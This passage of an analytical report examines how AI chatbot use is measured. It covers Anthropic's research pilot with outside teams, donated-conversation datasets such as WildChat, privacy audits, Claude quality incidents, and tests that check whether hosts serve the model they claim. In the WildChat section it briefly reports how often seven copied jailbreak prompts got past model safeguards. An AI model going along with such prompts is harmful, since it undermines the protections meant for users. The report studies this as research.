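The main finding is that 56 per cent of tasks were consequential or high-stakes. That figure excludes the 34 per cent of conversations that contained no task to assess. Only about 37 per cent of all conversations involved a consequential or high-stakes task, so Anthropic overstates the result when it writes that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The consequential tier is also broad and would probably include the baker's letter asking the landlord for more time, because the letter affects someone outside the business.

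In response to a separate question, the model classified 7.8 per cent of all conversations as involving a high-stakes task. The share calculated from the four tiers is almost the same. This suggests that the model applied the definition consistently, though it could have made the same mistakes both times.

The study also measured how much control people kept. In 72 per cent of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, while in 18 per cent Claude worked alone or with minimal human input. That second share was 59 per cent for making slide decks and 5 per cent for personal medical guidance. Anthropic's first study had classed 43 per cent of Claude use as automation. Some of the difference may be a real change over more than a year, but the definitions also differ. Anthropic would count the baker's request and correction as automation, but the same exchange could easily count as human-led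 on the Stanford scale.

Another Stanford result is that in 41 per cent of conversations, users asked for the whole output at once, which put them at the bottom of the scale for breaking work into steps. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a habit of delegating rather than managing. It gives a quite different impression of how closely people supervise Claude than the 72 per cent does, although a person can delegate a whole letter and still be in charge of it.

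People used Claude's output unchanged in 21 per cent of ephemeral tasks and 13 per cent of high-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it in 60 per cent of consequential tasks but only 52 per cent of high-stakes tasks, where more of them asked for explanations instead. The paper gives two interpretations of this pattern. One, in the body of the paper, is that users are examining the output closely before they rely on it. The other, in the conclusion, is that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Finding out which is right would require reading a sample of the conversations, and even that would miss any editing people did after they left Claude.

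About half of the conversations (49.7 per cent) contained friction, which the team defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. The most common source, at 42 per cent of these cases, was a vague request that Claude misunderstood. Users took steps to fix the problem in 79 per cent of cases. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, 82 per cent of the conversations ended productively, meaning that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. This doesn't show that challenging Claude improves results, because people who know a subject well may be more likely both to object and to get what they need. In addition, a Claude model judged which conversations had gone well.

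The paper also reports that Claude taught the user something in 67 per cent of the conversations in which someone was trying to learn. The team excluded the other 30 per cent of conversations, so the share of all conversations is 47 per cent. Claude taught at similar rates in the 19 countries with enough data, but people in countries that scored higher on an index of government readiness for AI asked for explanations more often and used the output directly less often.

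### Early results from Oxford and METR

The other two teams' results are preliminary, and they come from Anthropic's August summary.

The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Users tended to engage intellectually when Claude behaved eccentrically, and to be satisfied when it simply helped. The team also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

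The link between Claude's warmth and users' mood could run in either direction, since friendly people may draw friendlier answers. It could also come partly from the measurement, because if one model rates both sides of a conversation, a generally pleasant tone may raise both scores.

METR studied how much time coding agents save. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that estimate with the time the task actually took. Anthropic chose a sampling period spanning a model release so that METR could compare older and newer models. In the early findings, newer models save significantly more time.

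METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster. Its author considered this a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One reason for caution is that people give an agent jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and a user does not save ten hours when Claude finishes a ten-hour job that nobody would have done by hand.

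For the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The correlation is useful but does not show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude doubled the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect but the estimated speed-up would be twice what it should be. A constant error would cancel out when comparing two models, so the finding about newer models is more credible than any single figure for time saved. That finding could still be wrong if people gave the newer model different kinds of work. The sample was also limited to consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

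### Labels that nobody could check

All three studies depend on Claude's judgement, and a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category without anyone noticing. Anthropic's own researchers address this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They relied on WildChat for testing, but its conversations are more casual and creative than those on Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

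Shao and colleagues describe their tests in enough detail to judge them. For each question, they labelled ten random WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The model's labels matched theirs 56 per cent of the time at first. They improved the wording until the match reached 100 per cent, but they measured this on the same conversations they had used to improve it. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still have been weak evidence, since a model that is right three times out of four gets ten in a row right about 6 per cent of the time.

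They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured variation as H / log K, where H is the Shannon entropy of the labels and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Task stakes scored 0.75. A high score rules out a question that puts everything in one category, but it is not evidence that the labels are correct, because a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

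The team acknowledges that it could not check its labels against Claude conversations. It expects only "a small number" to be wrong, which may be true, but neither test can show this.

Anthropic warns that Clio's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation, and that nobody should cite them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. This problem is probably worst for the Oxford study. Anthropic also warns that two runs on the same data will sort open-ended answers into different groups, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The Stanford study used fixed categories for stakes and control. Its figures for the sources of friction and for users' responses come from open-ended groups, so they are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

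Researchers can check some labels against telemetry without reading the conversations. In an earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions a model had labelled as creating or modifying code. The same approach could support parts of METR's analysis, but it cannot establish whether a task was high-stakes or a user was frustrated.

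### What the privacy audit covered

Researchers are kept away from the text because conversations can identify people even without their names. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of its interviews with 1,250 professionals, who had agreed to the release. A month later, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reported that AI agents could re-identify participants.

Anthropic released only aggregate data for the pilot, and the Imperial College London audit identified nobody in it. The auditors looked for four kinds of harm, listed in Anthropic's threat model in the appendix: linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group such as one local congregation, and revealing an organisation's secret plans. The imagined attacker is a competent outsider with public information and the most capable AI models, but no access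 to Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic drops groups with too few users. It also considers how few people an attacker could narrow a group down to, but sets no fixed limit because the harm depends on how sensitive the subject is. Narrowing a group to twenty people who like swimming would be much less serious than narrowing it to twenty who want advice on ending a relationship. Readers can still work out some hidden counts. If a group has 100 conversations and the published shares are 70 per cent low frustration and 29 per cent medium, the remaining conversation must be high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures.

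The audit gives less assurance about repeated releases. Anthropic argues that an attacker gains little by combining studies, since each used its own random sample and period. But it says it would have to reconsider if it allowed research that followed use over time, as regular measurement would.

After Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio, the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted suggested that differential privacy might not be necessary for the real system, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason does not apply to the pilot, whose data are public. Ted also asked companies to explain why they do without provable protection, and Anthropic partly does so in its threat model.

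### Permission and evidence

Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, applies an objection called "independence by permission" to AI companies' research partnerships. The objection is that even if a company never interferes with the findings, it decides who may study it, with which data and for how long. Michael Wagner used the phrase in *Science* in 2023 after observing academics and Meta jointly study the 2020 US election. He considered the research trustworthy but did not think the arrangement was a model for others.

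In 2024 Marsh worked with the research organisation AlgorithmWatch on a study of chatbots and regional elections in Germany. They asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in users' prompts, but had no enforceable right to the data at the time. Microsoft provided some figures, mostly monthly counts for specific keywords, but the researchers could not refine their request after seeing them. Anthropic's partners got far richer data in 2026, but they could not refine their requests either, because each had only one run on Claude conversations.

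The pilot's contract answers the part of the objection about publication, because Anthropic cannot block a result for being unflattering and anyone can reanalyse the public data. These terms are more generous than those for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose the removal. However, the pilot's contract also protects confidential information, and a study of a more commercially sensitive subject would be a harder test of how Anthropic uses that protection.

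The contract addresses only part of the objection. Anthropic chose the teams, left out its business customers, drew the samples and had the final say over which data to share. It also decides whether there will be another round, so researchers who want to take part again have a reason to stay on good terms with it, a pressure that a legal right to the data would remove.

Leading AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure the results are useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations of its models will create meaningful oversight. Both works concern evaluation, but the distinction between access and evidence also applies to usage data, because even a fully independent team may have no way to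 tell whether its numbers are right.

The contract allows the teams to publish their methods and limits Anthropic's control over their conclusions. Because Stanford published its questions and Anthropic released the results, outsiders can find a misleading denominator or try the same questions on other chats. They cannot check how Anthropic drew the sample or whether Claude labelled the chats correctly.

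An accuracy audit could fill much of that gap. Suppose an outside auditor read 400 randomly chosen conversations, with the users' consent, and agreed with Claude's label in 80 per cent of them. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, precise enough to show whether a result like Stanford's 56 per cent is roughly right. People who consent may not be typical, so the auditor would also need to compare their conversations with the full sample. The audit would somewhat reduce privacy, but only for the users whose conversations the auditor read.

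## Conversations donated by users

Users can also give their conversations to researchers directly. The provider then can't control who studies the data or what questions they ask, and the researchers can read the conversations to check the labels a model gives them. The main weakness is that the sample includes only people who agreed to take part.

Researchers collect donations in three ways:

- They offer a free chatbot and record the conversations with the users' consent.
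- They write a browser extension that copies conversations from a service's website. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used one for Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Participants could remove sensitive passages on their own computers before they uploaded the file.
- They ask users to download their history from the provider and pass on the export file.

People who use a research chatbot know that strangers may read their messages, and Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that this can change what they write. An export file largely avoids this problem because it contains conversations from before the study. It can cover several years but ends on the day of the download, so researchers have to ask for a new file to see later conversations.

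### WildChat

WildChat, the public collection that the teams in Anthropic's pilot used to test their questions, came from two free chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (*WildChat*, 2024). One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm in a second box that the team could publish it. The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

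The chatbots recorded single exchanges, which the team joined into conversations by matching the earlier text sent with each request, the IP address (the number of the internet connection) and browser details. Software then searched for and removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links. The paper lists ten languages that this step covered, while the collection contains 68. The team also replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address, and added the country and state. The hash lets researchers follow one connection over time, but one revealing conversation could identify the person behind all the others with the same hash.

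WildChat's first full release had 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Karnam and colleagues report that the collection later grew to 4,743,336. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed about 3.2 million of these in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* and found that 39 per cent began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others. These repetitive conversations came mostly from people who used the free service to run automated jobs. One template for a playful character in a video game's group chat accounts for 200,698 conversations. About 95 per cent of WildChat's users appear only once. Information about ordinary users therefore grew much less than the number of conversations did.

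Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over the first release, and at least one of them flagged 10.5 per cent of user messages as toxic. Both flagged only 3.7 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tool. The share of toxic replies from the chatbots fell sharply after June 2023, which the team attributes mainly to OpenAI's update to its models that month. Outsiders can therefore detect a change in a service from donated conversations, though here they did so long afterwards.

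The team also counted uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts, which people copy from the internet to get around a model's safeguards. An attempt counted as a success if a classifier flagged the reply. The success rate ranged from 16 to 71 per cent across the prompts, and comes to about 52 per cent over all 9,845 attempts.

Other researchers have used WildChat to study different questions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 of its English conversations for AI failures. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied how people word their requests and found that these wording habits form within three to five conversations, according to Hicke and Tomlinson's summary.

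### How typical the conversations are

Zhao and colleagues expected their users to come disproportionately from the IT world and from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link. Hicke and Tomlinson could test this because Tomlinson's job at Microsoft gave them access to private conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They ran the same classifier on both datasets, so the gaps between them cannot be due to different definitions. The table shows the share of conversations on selected subjects among users who were active on one to ten days.

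| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Health and medicine | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Programming is over-represented in WildChat, but creative writing is much more so. WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones, yet even Copilot's most active users spent only 6.4 per cent of their conversations on creative writing. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since people reach it from a search engine, and in early April 2024 about 62 per cent of its conversations were simple requests for facts. The comparison is strong evidence that WildChat differs from one mainstream service, but it doesn't show what mix is typical across all services. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*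 (2026) sensibly uses WildChat and similar collections to see what people ask about politics, without estimating how many AI users do so.

Export files come from real accounts, but their donors are unusual too. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded casual users. Sixty-one per cent of the donors were men, and only four were 65 or older. Each donor received $5 for the conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files, so the payments totalled at most $3,600 for 138,000 conversations and the additional material.

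Willingness to donate can also depend on what a study is trying to measure. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people were more likely to donate their chats if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. They were less likely to donate if they used the service intensively or reported higher well-being. An uncorrected analysis of the chats could therefore make Character.AI's users look unhappier than they are. The study adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured traits.

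An unusual sample is the right one for some questions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from 19 people, many of whom said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use these logs to study how such conversations develop, but not to estimate how common they are.

### What donors' other records add

Researchers can link donated conversations to facts about the donor if the donor answers a survey or supplies other records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with each person's age and gender.

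They sorted the conversations with the prompt that Anthropic uses to separate work, coursework and personal use. About 21 per cent were work, 20 per cent coursework and the rest personal. Anthropic's figures for its consumer app in February 2026 were roughly 46, 12 and 42 per cent. Differences in the product and its users can explain this gap, but the wording of the prompt can't, because it was the same. The donors did small paid tasks on the website Clickworker, many were students, and few had office jobs. Their work share is closer to the 27 per cent that Chatterji and colleagues reported for ChatGPT worldwide.

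The researchers also grouped the conversations without using the providers' categories. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2 per cent, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria. Uses like these are not visible in broad categories such as "seeking information".

The most striking trend is the growth of conversations in which users share feelings or reflections, which by the model's count reached about a fifth of the total in every country. But when one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35 per cent of those the model had put in this category belonged there, and the model had identified 78 per cent of those that did. If these rates hold generally, a measured share of 20 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 9 per cent (20 × 0.35 / 0.78). The growth may well be real, since the share rose for 81 per cent of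 the users the researchers followed over time. The comparisons between men and women or between age groups are weaker, because only four of the 21 differences that first looked reliable remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the times of donated ChatGPT conversations with records of the donors' participation in studies on Prolific to see when they had asked ChatGPT for help with a study. The 408 donors, who used ChatGPT weekly, had done this in 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, although 68 per cent of them had done it at least once.

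In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI in this way. About 63 per cent of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43 per cent of the sample should have said yes. Some people may have lied, but others may have forgotten, since the average donor had completed more than 1,700 studies.

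A few people can strongly affect the results from a donated sample. In the same data, 21 donors accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would fall from 1 to 0.4 per cent. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their chats to add their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Those who refused used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is reassuring, but nobody can check whether they used it more often to complete studies.

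Researchers can combine donated conversations with health records or questionnaires to study questions that no provider's published statistics address. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), donors who scored at least 10 on a standard depression questionnaire sought emotional or practical support in 19.8 per cent of their health conversations, compared with 12.5 per cent for other donors.

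### People who never agreed

When a baker donates a conversation asking for help with a letter about late rent, the donation includes the landlord's details. The baker has consented, but the landlord hasn't and will probably never know about it. The same applies to the partners, patients, colleagues and employers whom people describe to chatbots.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed names and contact details in the donor's browser, before the file reached them. They acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes descriptions of workplaces, life events and other people. For example, "My sister, who runs the only pharmacy in the village" could identify someone without naming her. Letting donors edit their files helps only a little, because the average donor in this study had 162 conversations and few people would reread them all. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sent text to AI companies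 for sorting, under terms that forbid the companies to train on it.

They therefore decided against a public release like WildChat's. A donor is much easier to identify from several years of chats linked to age, gender and country than from a single anonymous chat. They published only the labels for each conversation and some facts about the donor, and academics can apply to see part of the text if they agree not to identify anyone. This protects third parties better, but it makes the labels harder for outsiders to check. The risk of identification grows with every fact that a study adds. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) combined the chats of 212 people in India with their search and YouTube histories, religion, caste, income and voting preference.

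### Three ways to open the data

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil rights group, compares donation with two alternatives, in which companies publish transparency reports on how people use their services or share data directly with researchers. Nicholas thought that donation raised few privacy concerns. That is true for the donors, but their conversations can also contain information about other people, such as a landlord. Transparency reports carry little privacy risk, but companies can turn them into marketing. Direct sharing could give the fullest picture, but it carries the greatest risk to users because they may not have agreed to it.

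When the report came out in August 2024, Nicholas knew of no major AI company that had tried direct sharing or published meaningful usage figures. Companies have since done both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish usage statistics, and Anthropic's 2026 pilot matches his suggestion that companies could run queries for researchers.

Donation has advanced mostly through researchers' own efforts. Nicholas wanted companies to build a "share your data with researchers" option, or a programming interface that let users grant and withdraw access. The studies from 2025 and 2026 instead relied on ordinary export files and an extension built by researchers. In 2024 ChatGPT was the only one of the five chatbots he checked that let users download their chats, which helps explain why so much of this research is about ChatGPT.

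Extensions also carry a legal risk. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers used an extension to collect the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but the commission said the agreement did not forbid the project. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data this way with users' permission.

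### The right to a copy

An export file gives donors a firmer legal footing, at least in Europe. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally within a month of asking. Karnam and colleagues relied on this right for their study, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reused the files of 80 of their donors to examine what ChatGPT stores in its memory about users. The right belongs to the user, so researchers still need each donor's consent.

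Half of the 300 donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not normally apply to an American company's customers. California has a similar law, but most Americans in other states depend on OpenAI's willingness to offer the download.

The proposed *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill by US Representative Valerie Foushee, would give American users a legal right to copies of their chat logs, which providers now supply as a courtesy. A provider that keeps a user's chat log would have to store it in a "portable, readily-usable, downloadable, and human and machine-readable format" and supply it on request. The bill defines the log to include the chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages. This matters for research because Nicholas found that downloads from other services often omit what the user was responding to. Providers could not raise prices or reduce quality for people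 who ask for their logs, and users could sue over violations. However, the access clause sets no deadline for supplying logs and covers only those the provider has kept.

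## Finding faults in a service while people are using it

Users also share conversations with the provider itself when they report a bad answer through an app's feedback button. In August and September 2025, such reports helped Anthropic find three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Claude kept running throughout, and most of its answers were fine.

NIST would classify an unresponsive service as an operational problem and worse answers as a functionality problem. Users will notice an error message, but they often can't tell when an answer is worse than usual.

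### Three overlapping faults in Claude

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Software changes on 25 and 26 August added two more faults. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its machines sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

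| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong characters appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; last fix on 12 September |

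The routing fault affected some people much more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and was below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

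The missing-token fault was the hardest to reproduce. Claude picks each token from a list of the most likely candidates, and a fast approximate method for finding them sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden the problem since December 2024, but engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault's appearance depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

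Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, a status post in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two faults and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. The post described the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected only as "a small percentage". Anthropic published the figures of 16 and 30 per cent in its full account about a week later.

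### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to a small group of users first. These tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially ones users have not reported, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. The feedback button partly solves this problem because users can choose to send the conversation, which gives engineers much more information than a complaint on a public forum.

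Testing can easily miss a small fault. Suppose a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random. The probability that 100 independent test prompts all miss it is 0.992^100, or about 0.45, so the tester has about a 55 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 373 prompts. In the worst hour of the routing fault, when it affected 16 per cent of requests, 18 prompts would have been enough for a 95 per cent chance.

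The prompts also have to be independent. If the tester sends 100 prompts as ten conversations of ten messages, and each conversation stays on one server, the test has only about ten independent tries. The chance of encountering the fault then falls to about 8 per cent.

A tester can receive an answer from a faulty server without noticing the fault. A Thai word in an English answer is a strong clue, but suppose a faulty server gets 70 per cent of test questions right when a healthy one gets 90 per cent. A single wrong answer isn't enough to identify the fault, since healthy servers make mistakes too. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, overall accuracy falls from 90 to 89.84 per cent. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop would need roughly 220,000 prompts, even if they knew the healthy rate exactly. If the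 fault affected 16 per cent of requests, they would need about 600.

Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Testing the live service matters because the routing fault came from how the live system distributed work, so a test on a correctly configured server would never have detected it.

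### Similar faults since then

Anthropic had a comparable problem in spring 2026, this time in its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
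- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between tool uses. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

Again, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Many staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the memory bug in most sessions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

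None of these changes affected Anthropic's API. A customer who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong while the coding tool was getting worse. Outside testers therefore need to test the product people use, including its default settings.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool Codex in October 2025 and found several small problems rather than one large fault. One problem made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The company also checked whether users served by particular machines were less likely to keep using Codex, and removed some older hardware that did slightly worse in tests.

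In May 2026 the head of Codex acknowledged on social media that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI sometimes produced garbled or repetitive output during complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links these failures to heavy load, so a tester might have missed them when few people were using the service.

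These accounts are unusually candid, but they cover only faults that users noticed and complained about, so they are poor evidence of how often quality drops.

### What customers can measure from outside

A customer can measure a service without the provider's help by sending it requests at regular intervals. The customer can calculate uptime and the error rate from the share of requests that get an answer, and measure speed by timing the first token and the complete answer. To detect changes in the model, the customer has to send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the results with earlier ones. One run of each prompt is not enough, because answers vary even when the model has not changed.

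These measurements can disagree. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, compares hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and gives each host the same tests of tool use, difficult academic questions and long documents. The table shows six of the 15 hosts in the company's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

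| Host | Accuracy compared with the reference | Failed requests | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% | 11.3 |
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% | 4.8 |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 24.0% | 77.4 |
| Cerebras | 92% | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% | 16.9 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% | 6.4 |

Google Vertex had no failed requests but the lowest accuracy of all 15. DeepInfra failed on almost a quarter of requests, yet its accuracy was close to the reference. A customer who watched only uptime would have wrongly ranked Google Vertex above DeepInfra for answer quality.

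A host can get a low score without having swapped the model. Some hosts cut answers off before the model has finished reasoning, and others mishandle tool calls, the instructions a model writes to operate other software. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the comparison in August, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on the tool-use test, against 37 per cent for the reference. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier comparison with even larger gaps, in which the same model's scores on a mathematics competition ranged from 36.7 to 93.3 per cent.

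Artificial Analysis repeats each test between 3 and 25 times and calculates a margin of error, which makes the large gaps credible. But its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots, not live monitoring, so a host could break its service the next day and keep its good score until the next test.

### Testing whether a host serves the model it names

A host can save money by running a compressed version of a model or replacing it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting such changes. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts to both the host and a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The tester then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

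It compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. A is the average number of matches between two trusted answers, B the average between two of the host's answers, and C the average between a trusted answer and one from the host. The distance between the two sets is A + B − 2C. If all three averages are 12, the distance is 0. If A and B are 12 but C is 9, the distance is 6, because answers from the same set match at more positions than answers from different sets.

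Some distance between the two sets of answers will arise by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, then repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, the host's answers probably come from a different distribution.

In trials with known alterations, such as compression, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4 per cent of attempts. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, and some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every version from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the paper discloses this conflict of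 interest. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

A difference can come from a hidden watermark in the text, or from the different software and settings that honest hosts use, rather than from a decline in quality. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, and warned that the test can produce false results. The test's chance of detecting compression in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

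Replacing the model for only a fraction of requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer is under a trusted copy of the model. A host's configuration shifts this measure for all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds a few answers that remain unlikely after the tester corrects for the common shift. With 200 requests and 10 per cent of answers from a substitute, the method had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the swap in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to allow for legitimate differences between hosts, detected no swaps at 10 per cent substitution in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared the two methods.

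The new method also misses some substitutions. It failed to detect a 10 per cent swap, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an older version of the same model served by the developer itself with default settings. The lowest swap rate tested was 5 per cent, still six times the initial rate of Claude's routing fault.

Both methods need a trusted copy of the model, which customers of Claude or ChatGPT do not have. These customers can instead compare new answers with saved ones to see whether the service has changed, or compare a reseller with the official service. *KBF* (2026) compares resellers with the official service using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones that the model consistently gets wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. But it treats the official service as the standard, so it would not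 reveal a fault that the official service and the reseller share.

The makers of open-weight models can make it easier to check services that run them. Moonshot AI released a free testing tool alongside its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the scores of Moonshot's own service, such as 98.4 on a 2025 mathematics competition, so customers know what a correct installation should achieve.

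### Status pages and independent monitors

Providers report outages quickly. On 24 August 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 04:50 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows the first public notice at 05:06, 16 minutes later, and the errors ended at 07:36. The 2025 routing fault, by contrast, went on for about four weeks before Anthropic opened a public incident.

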